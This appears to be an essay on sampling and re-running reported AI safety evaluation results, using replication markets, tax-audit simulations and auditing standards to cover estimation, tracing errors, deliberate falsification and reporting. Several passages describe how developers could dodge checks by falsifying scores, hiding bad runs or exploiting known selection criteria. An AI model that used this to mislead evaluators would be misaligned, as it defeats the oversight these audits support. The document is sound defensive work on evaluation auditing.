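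Suppose a share costs 0.50 tokens and pays one token if the study replicates, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. If the organisers will definitely repeat the study, the share is worth 0.60 tokens on average and the trader should buy it. If the study will probably end up in the middle of the ranking, where nobody will repeat it, the trader should expect to lose the 0.50. Sensible traders would then bet only on studies they expect to rank near the top or bottom. The prices in the middle would be meaningless, and so would the ranking, because a badly priced study might belong at one of the ends.

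With two draws from 17, each study in the middle has a 2 in 17 chance of being repeated. The organisers compensated by paying 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5 tokens for each correct share in a drawn study. On average the trader's share is again worth

2/17 × 8.5 × 0.60 = 0.60 tokens

so it pays to bet honestly on every study. The multiplier is one divided by the selection probability, the same weight that the checker gives to a wrong result from the random share.

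Holzmeister and colleagues note that the rule for selecting studies can vary with the purpose. Repeating the studies with the lowest market prices finds the most false claims, while repeating those priced near 50% settles the most uncertainty. Anyone using betting to choose which AI results to re-run would also need at least one random draw, whichever rule they followed.

### Targeting and estimating at the same time

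The tax simulation shows what an inspector gives up by drawing at random when they also want a fair estimate of the total. Henderson and colleagues designed a method, similar to the one in the invented case, that sorts returns into groups by predicted unpaid tax. It gives returns in the riskier groups a higher chance of selection and draws at random within each group. It then uses Horvitz–Thompson weights to estimate the average unpaid tax across all returns.

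| How the program chose 600 returns a year | Tax recovered | Bias in the estimate | Typical spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| At random, weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest amounts, some at random; estimate from a predictive model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
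| The same choices; estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |

Bias is how far the estimate was off on average over 20 repetitions, and spread is how much it varied between them. Picking only the highest predicted amounts gave estimates that varied little but were consistently wrong, which is probably the most dangerous combination for someone who wants to report a single figure. Weighted random draws removed nearly all the bias and recovered about 5% less money, a difference within the simulation's margin of error. A slightly different setting recovered $1 million less than that but reduced the spread from 31.0% to 24.5%.

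The estimate in the last row should also be unbiased in theory, but the random part was so small that some error remained even after averaging 20 repetitions, and single estimates were often far off.

A checker who picks results at random won't necessarily find many fewer errors. But if 600 audits a year still left a typical spread of 31%, six re-runs are too few to give a useful estimate of how many results are wrong.

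### What a replication rate leaves out

Of the 26 studies that Holzmeister and colleagues repeated, 14 replicated, or 54%. That rate may not hold for all 41 studies, because the organisers deliberately picked 24 of the 26 from the two ends of the ranking and drew only two at random from the middle. Neither of those two replicated, so if they represent the middle, only 14 of the 41 studies would replicate, or 34%. Allowing for the uncertainty in two draws, the true figure could be anywhere from 34% to 63%.

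Even a precise figure for the 41 studies would cover only one chosen finding per paper, from one journal over four years, in experiments that used a single online workforce. The researchers started with 44 papers and dropped three that they couldn't feasibly repeat. A checker of AI evaluations will also be unable to re-run some results, because the prompts are secret or the model versions have been deleted, and the results that are hardest to repeat may be less reliable than the rest.

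A developer could pass every re-run while hiding its worst results, so searching the run log is just as necessary when re-runs go well. Replication rates in science have a similar limit. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu, 2022) shows that the rate can't reveal whether journals suppress studies that found nothing, because it is calculated only from significant findings. In the paper's example, the rate is 77% whether journals publish everything, publish only significant findings, or prefer insignificant ones. Many people had blamed such suppression for the low rates in two earlier projects, which reported 36% in psychology and 61% in economics after aiming for 92%.

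Vu also explains why we should expect low replication rates. On average, studies that cross the significance cut-off have had some luck, which a repeat won't share. In Vu's example, a drug's true effect is 2.5, but the significant studies report an average of 2.99. Researchers who plan a repeat around the inflated figure use too small a sample and often fail to detect the true effect. Vu estimates that problems of this kind account for the whole shortfall in the economics project and about two-thirds of the shortfall in psychology.

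The same thing will happen to odd AI scores. The checker picked result D because it scored 61% where other evidence predicted 76%. If nobody made a mistake, the low score probably reflects both bad luck and a real weakness that the prediction missed. Weighting the two figures by their precision gives a best guess of about 67% for the true score. The checker should expect a re-run on new questions to score about 6 points higher even if the developer did everything right. Anyone who didn't know this could easily mistake the rise for evidence that the developer had understated the score.

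### What carries over to a list of 40

With ten re-runs on a list of only 40 results, targeting can find at most four times as many errors as random selection does on average. If ten or fewer results are wrong, ten perfectly targeted re-runs would find them all, and ten random ones would find a quarter of them on average. The limit was much higher for the tax program, which picked about one return in 17.

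The checker also has very little data to learn from. Before the tax program made its first targeted choice, it had the results of 600 random audits and about 500 facts from each return. At ten re-runs per model, a checker would need 60 models to collect that many results, and by then developers would have replaced most of the tests. The betting study, which had 41 items and relied on human judgment, is a better guide to what a checker can do, but its results were among the least conclusive.

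A checker's own estimates can make targeting look better than it is. In the invented case, multiplying each result's chance of a decision-changing error by the chance that a re-run would reveal it suggests that re-running A, C, D and E would find about 0.25 such errors in total. If the other 36 results are all like B, six random re-runs would find about 0.05. Targeting therefore looks seven times as good per re-run, but that figure comes entirely from the guesses the checker used to choose the targets, and none of the studies found an advantage that large.

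Targeting is still worth keeping, because it did at least as well as random selection on the main measure in all of these studies, and its advantage was clearest for the most serious errors. But if the true advantage is closer to twofold than sevenfold, the checker gives up less by choosing six of the ten re-runs at random.

The random share also lets a checker test over time whether targeting finds more errors. If 50% of targeted re-runs and 10% of random ones revealed a discrepancy, records from about five models, with 20 targeted and 30 random re-runs in total, would probably be enough to show the difference. If the rates were 30% and 10%, it would take about 13 models. A single checker might need years to collect that many, but several checkers could do it much sooner by pooling their results, provided they recorded their reasons for each choice in the same way.

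## What to do and say after the first re-runs

Suppose the checker has finished the ten re-runs, and one of the six randomly drawn results, F, was wrong. F is a test of 200 virology questions with a threshold of 60%. The developer reported 44%, about what the previous model had scored, so F looked neither close to its threshold nor odd. The re-run scored 62%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about 4.9 points.

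### Tracing the cause

The checker should first look for a mistake in the re-run by confirming the model version and settings, then comparing the two runs question by question. Suppose the re-run has more correct answers than the developer's run, and nearly all the extra ones are long. The system card gives a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, but the developer's log shows that its run used a limit of 2,000. Someone had left the lower limit in a settings file after a trial run, and the grader marked the unfinished answers wrong.

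The developer should see this finding before anyone publishes it. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a company correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions at set points, and recording its response. The freeze prevents anyone from changing the logs during this discussion.

Once the checker knows the cause, it can work out which other results to examine.

| Cause | What else to check |
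|---|---|
| A copying mistake | Every score from the same spreadsheet or script, against the raw counts |
| A wrong setting | The logs of all runs that used the same settings file |
| The wrong model version | All results from the same batch of runs |
| A lenient grader | A sample of the same person's or program's other marks |
| A team that retested until the score was low enough | The same team's other results just below a threshold |

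Most of these checks need no re-runs at first. In the invented case, the checker learns from the logs that four other results used the faulty file. One of them is C, which the checker has already re-run. Its score rose from 40% to 50%, which the checker reasonably attributed to chance because the test had only 30 tasks. The faulty file now seems a more likely explanation, and the new score is at C's threshold. The checker re-runs the other three and finds two of them wrong. The limit did not affect the third because its test needed only short answers.

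The checker then applies the developer's decision rule to the new scores. Averaging F's new score of 62% with the faulty 44% would make no sense. The new score is close to F's threshold, and there is about a 72% chance that the true score is at least 60%, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards or run a longer test.

After F, the checker should also reconsider results that never used the file. The PCAOB tells auditors who find more errors than they had assumed to revise their risk assessments and reconsider other tests based on those assessments. If the checker allowed for errors of 5 points when deciding which results were material, it should repeat that step with a larger error, since it has now found one of 18 points. Result B is 20 points below its threshold, and that margin now looks less safe.

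If a re-run reveals a wrong setting, the checker should also reassess the developer's controls, such as a rule that a second person approves the settings before each run. One miss proves little, since even a useful control may catch only half of all errors. But if the logs show that approvals were often missing, the checker should not rely on the control at all. If the checker had counted on it to catch half the errors, and on expected scores to catch half the remainder, the audit risk model would now require 13 random draws instead of 10.

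### When the error may be deliberate

A leftover setting is an ordinary mistake. Auditors also have to consider whether an error came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud. The PCAOB says that discovering fraud ordinarily requires them to consider the implications more broadly than discovering a mistake does.

The same reasoning holds for AI results. A faulty settings file affects only the results that used it, and the checker can list those. But someone who falsifies scores chooses which ones to falsify, and would probably avoid any that a checker was likely to re-run, so the false results may share no component. That person may also have kept the logs and written the explanations that the checker accepted earlier.

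After finding deception, the checker has to review the evidence it already has. It should reopen the developer's explanations for odd scores, stop relying on the developer's internal controls, and look for records kept by someone other than the people involved, such as records of computing use. It should then re-run the results that helped the developer most, whatever software produced them. Even these steps may not expose sophisticated fraud.

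Careless mistakes are often hard to tell from deliberate ones. Suppose four wrong results all make the model look safer than it is. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, this would happen only one time in 16. But mistakes in running a test mostly lower the score, so carelessness could easily produce the same pattern. A log that someone edited after the run would be much stronger evidence of intent, as would five runs where the developer reported one. The checker can widen the search without proving intent if the files contradict the developer's account and nobody can explain why.

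### What one wrong result says about the rest

F came from the random share, so it is also evidence about the results that nobody re-ran. If all 36 results had the same chance of selection, finding one wrong among the six drawn gives an estimate of six wrong results in the 36. A wrong result in the group that was certain to be re-run adds only one to the estimated total.

The estimate of six is very rough. If 19 of the 36 were wrong, a random draw of six would still include at most one of them about 6.7% of the time. If 20 were wrong, it would do so about 4.9% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, up to 19 results could therefore be wrong, including F. That is more than half, so the checker can't even claim that most of the 36 are sound. (With the weighted draw of three results from each group, the limit would be about 18 if F was among the 12 riskier results and about 22 if it was among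 the other 24.)

If the checker drew another six results at random and they all held up, the limit would fall from 19 to 10. The checker should decide in advance how many results to add after finding an error, because otherwise it can keep drawing until the total looks acceptable.

The checker should keep the projection even after finding the cause, because results that never used the faulty file may have other faults. The estimate of six already covers the two wrong results from the follow-up re-runs, so the checker should not add them to it. Together with F, they only raise the minimum number of wrong results to three of the 36.

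Pooling the targeted and random re-runs is another easy mistake. The table compares a pooled estimate for all 40 results with one that projects only the errors in the random share.

| Wrong in the certain group (of 4) | Wrong in the random share (of 6) | Pooled estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

In the second row, the invented case where C and F are wrong, the two estimates nearly agree by luck. In the other rows, pooling understates the problem by a third or overstates it by up to four times. A reader who learns only that "two of ten re-runs failed" will assume that a fifth of the list is wrong, so the checker should always report the two groups separately.

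### Results that the checker could not re-run

Suppose the developer has deleted the model version behind result G, another of the six drawn results. Under the PCAOB's test for such cases, the auditor assumes that the missing item is wrong and checks whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the auditor doesn't need to examine the item. If it does, the auditor should consider other ways of getting the evidence.

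Counting G as wrong makes two wrong results out of six and raises the limit from 19 to 25. This doesn't change the checker's earlier conclusion that the draw couldn't show most of the results to be sound. If F and the other four had held up, G would matter more, because counting it as wrong would raise the limit from 13 to 19. It would then be worth reading G's transcripts, regrading the stored answers or testing the nearest surviving version. The report should describe these checks as substitutes for a re-run.

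Release depends only on result E, the test of the safety filter, so assuming that E is wrong reverses the decision. A checker who can't re-run E has to find other good evidence about the filter or decline to support the release.

Replacing G with an easier result would keep the sample at six but defeat the purpose of the draw. Suppose 12 of the 36 results can't be re-run and six of those 12 are wrong, while the other 24 are all sound. A checker who replaces every result that can't be re-run will always re-run six sound results and report a clean sample, although a sixth of the list is wrong. If the checker keeps the original draw, there will be at least one unconfirmed result 93% of the time, and readers will know that the check is incomplete.

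The reason for the gap matters too. The PCAOB wants auditors to consider whether being unable to examine an item affects their view of the fraud risk or of management's integrity. A deletion the day after the draw is more suspicious than a routine deletion months before the freeze.

#### Refusals

Sometimes a developer has the evidence but won't share it. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor who can't carry out a necessary procedure may have to give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts with a stated exception, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. If the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. *ISA 705 (Revised)*, an international standard published in South Africa by the audit regulator IRBA, also requires auditors to modify their opinion when they can't get sufficient evidence.

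Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and want disputes to go to arbitration. They cite the auditing standard AS 3105 as a precedent, but a disclaimer under that standard means only that the auditor gives no opinion. It is not a finding against the company.

The accountants' approach seems fairer for a single refusal, because a developer may have good reasons to keep test questions about biological weapons secret. The checker can record the result as unconfirmed and give no opinion on any decision that depends on it. If the developer refuses access mainly to results just below a threshold, the checker should report that pattern and treat the rest of the list as riskier.

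The PCAOB also requires a qualified opinion to use "except" or "exception", because "subject to" isn't forceful enough. The exception has to concern the possible effect on the accounts, not the restriction on the audit. A checker should therefore tell readers what could be wrong by writing "except for any change in the safeguard level that a re-run of G might have shown to be necessary", rather than "except that we could not re-run G".

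### What the report should disclose

Readers need to know how the checker selected which results to re-run in order to interpret the findings. The nearest existing template is the audit card, which Staufer and colleagues proposed as a standard way to describe an AI audit. Its six main parts cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what might compromise their integrity, and who reviewed the work. The card's "selection process" entry describes how the auditors were chosen, not how results were chosen, so a checker would have to add several items.

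| What to disclose | Entry in the invented case | Included in the audit card? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the result list | 40 reported results, plus any unreported runs in the log | Only as part of the general scope |
| Criteria | Materiality, distance from the threshold, odd scores and chance | Partly, as a justification of the method |
| Who chose | The checker, with no say for the developer | No |
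| Selection probabilities | 100% for four results, 17% for each of the other 36 | No |
| Results selected but not re-run | G, because the developer had deleted the model version | Partly, under exclusions and restricted access |
| When the developer learned of the choice | The morning the re-runs began | No |

The report should also state what would make its conclusions out of date. If the developer changes the filter's setting, for example, the re-run of E no longer applies to the product. None of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined included such a statement.

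Those reports were weakest on integrity, averaging 0.15 out of 2. Only three described how the organisation chose its auditors, any conflicts of interest or the contract. Two joint reviews from late 2024 by the British and American government institutes scored 1 for access and 0 for integrity. A METR update from January 2025 scored 0 for both. These scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so an evaluation can be good even if its report scored poorly.

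METR's more recent reports are more open about such terms. In its report on testing Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) disclosed that the agreement was unpaid, that it had API access over 10 business days and that it used five tasks for its capability tests. It also said that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. This statement is useful because readers could easily take an outside test as confirmation that the developer had applied its own rules correctly.

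In November, METR published two longer assessments. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

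The second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives separate verdicts on two claims. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A checker should separate its conclusions in the same way, because a wrong score can undermine a decision about a threshold without showing that the model is dangerous.

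METR's table of evidence is a good model for a table of all 40 results, though these assessments don't show how to report selection probabilities because they didn't draw at random from a list of reported scores. Each row would give the result's selection probability and show whether the checker re-ran it, whether it held up and whether the developer redacted the details. The checker should get the right to publish this table before starting work, even if the developer can remove some of the scores.

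### Whether to publish the criteria

Developers will also read the report and can use the selection criteria to prepare for the next round. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for disclosure so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and other evaluators can repeat it. According to a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute makes an exception for sensitive details, such as test data on weapons or hacking, because publishing them could help attackers or let models learn the answers. Publishing selection criteria creates neither risk, so the case for keeping them secret depends on how much a developer could gain from knowing them.

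The developer probably wouldn't gain much from knowing the criteria, because it can already guess the main ones. The Frontier Model Forum has published its own, and UK AISI reports that the French evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with whatever is relevant to a decision. It would also be good if developers checked their results near thresholds more carefully because they expected a re-run.

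Developers who know the rule may take less care with results it is unlikely to select, or falsify them. Choosing some re-runs at random limits this risk, so the checker can publish the full rule after the re-runs, then set new tolerances and weights for the next model.

When the developer learns what will be re-run matters more than whether the selection is kept secret. Readers can't tell from ten matching scores whether the developer had enough notice to prepare, so the report should give the dates when the developer received the criteria and the list of selected results.
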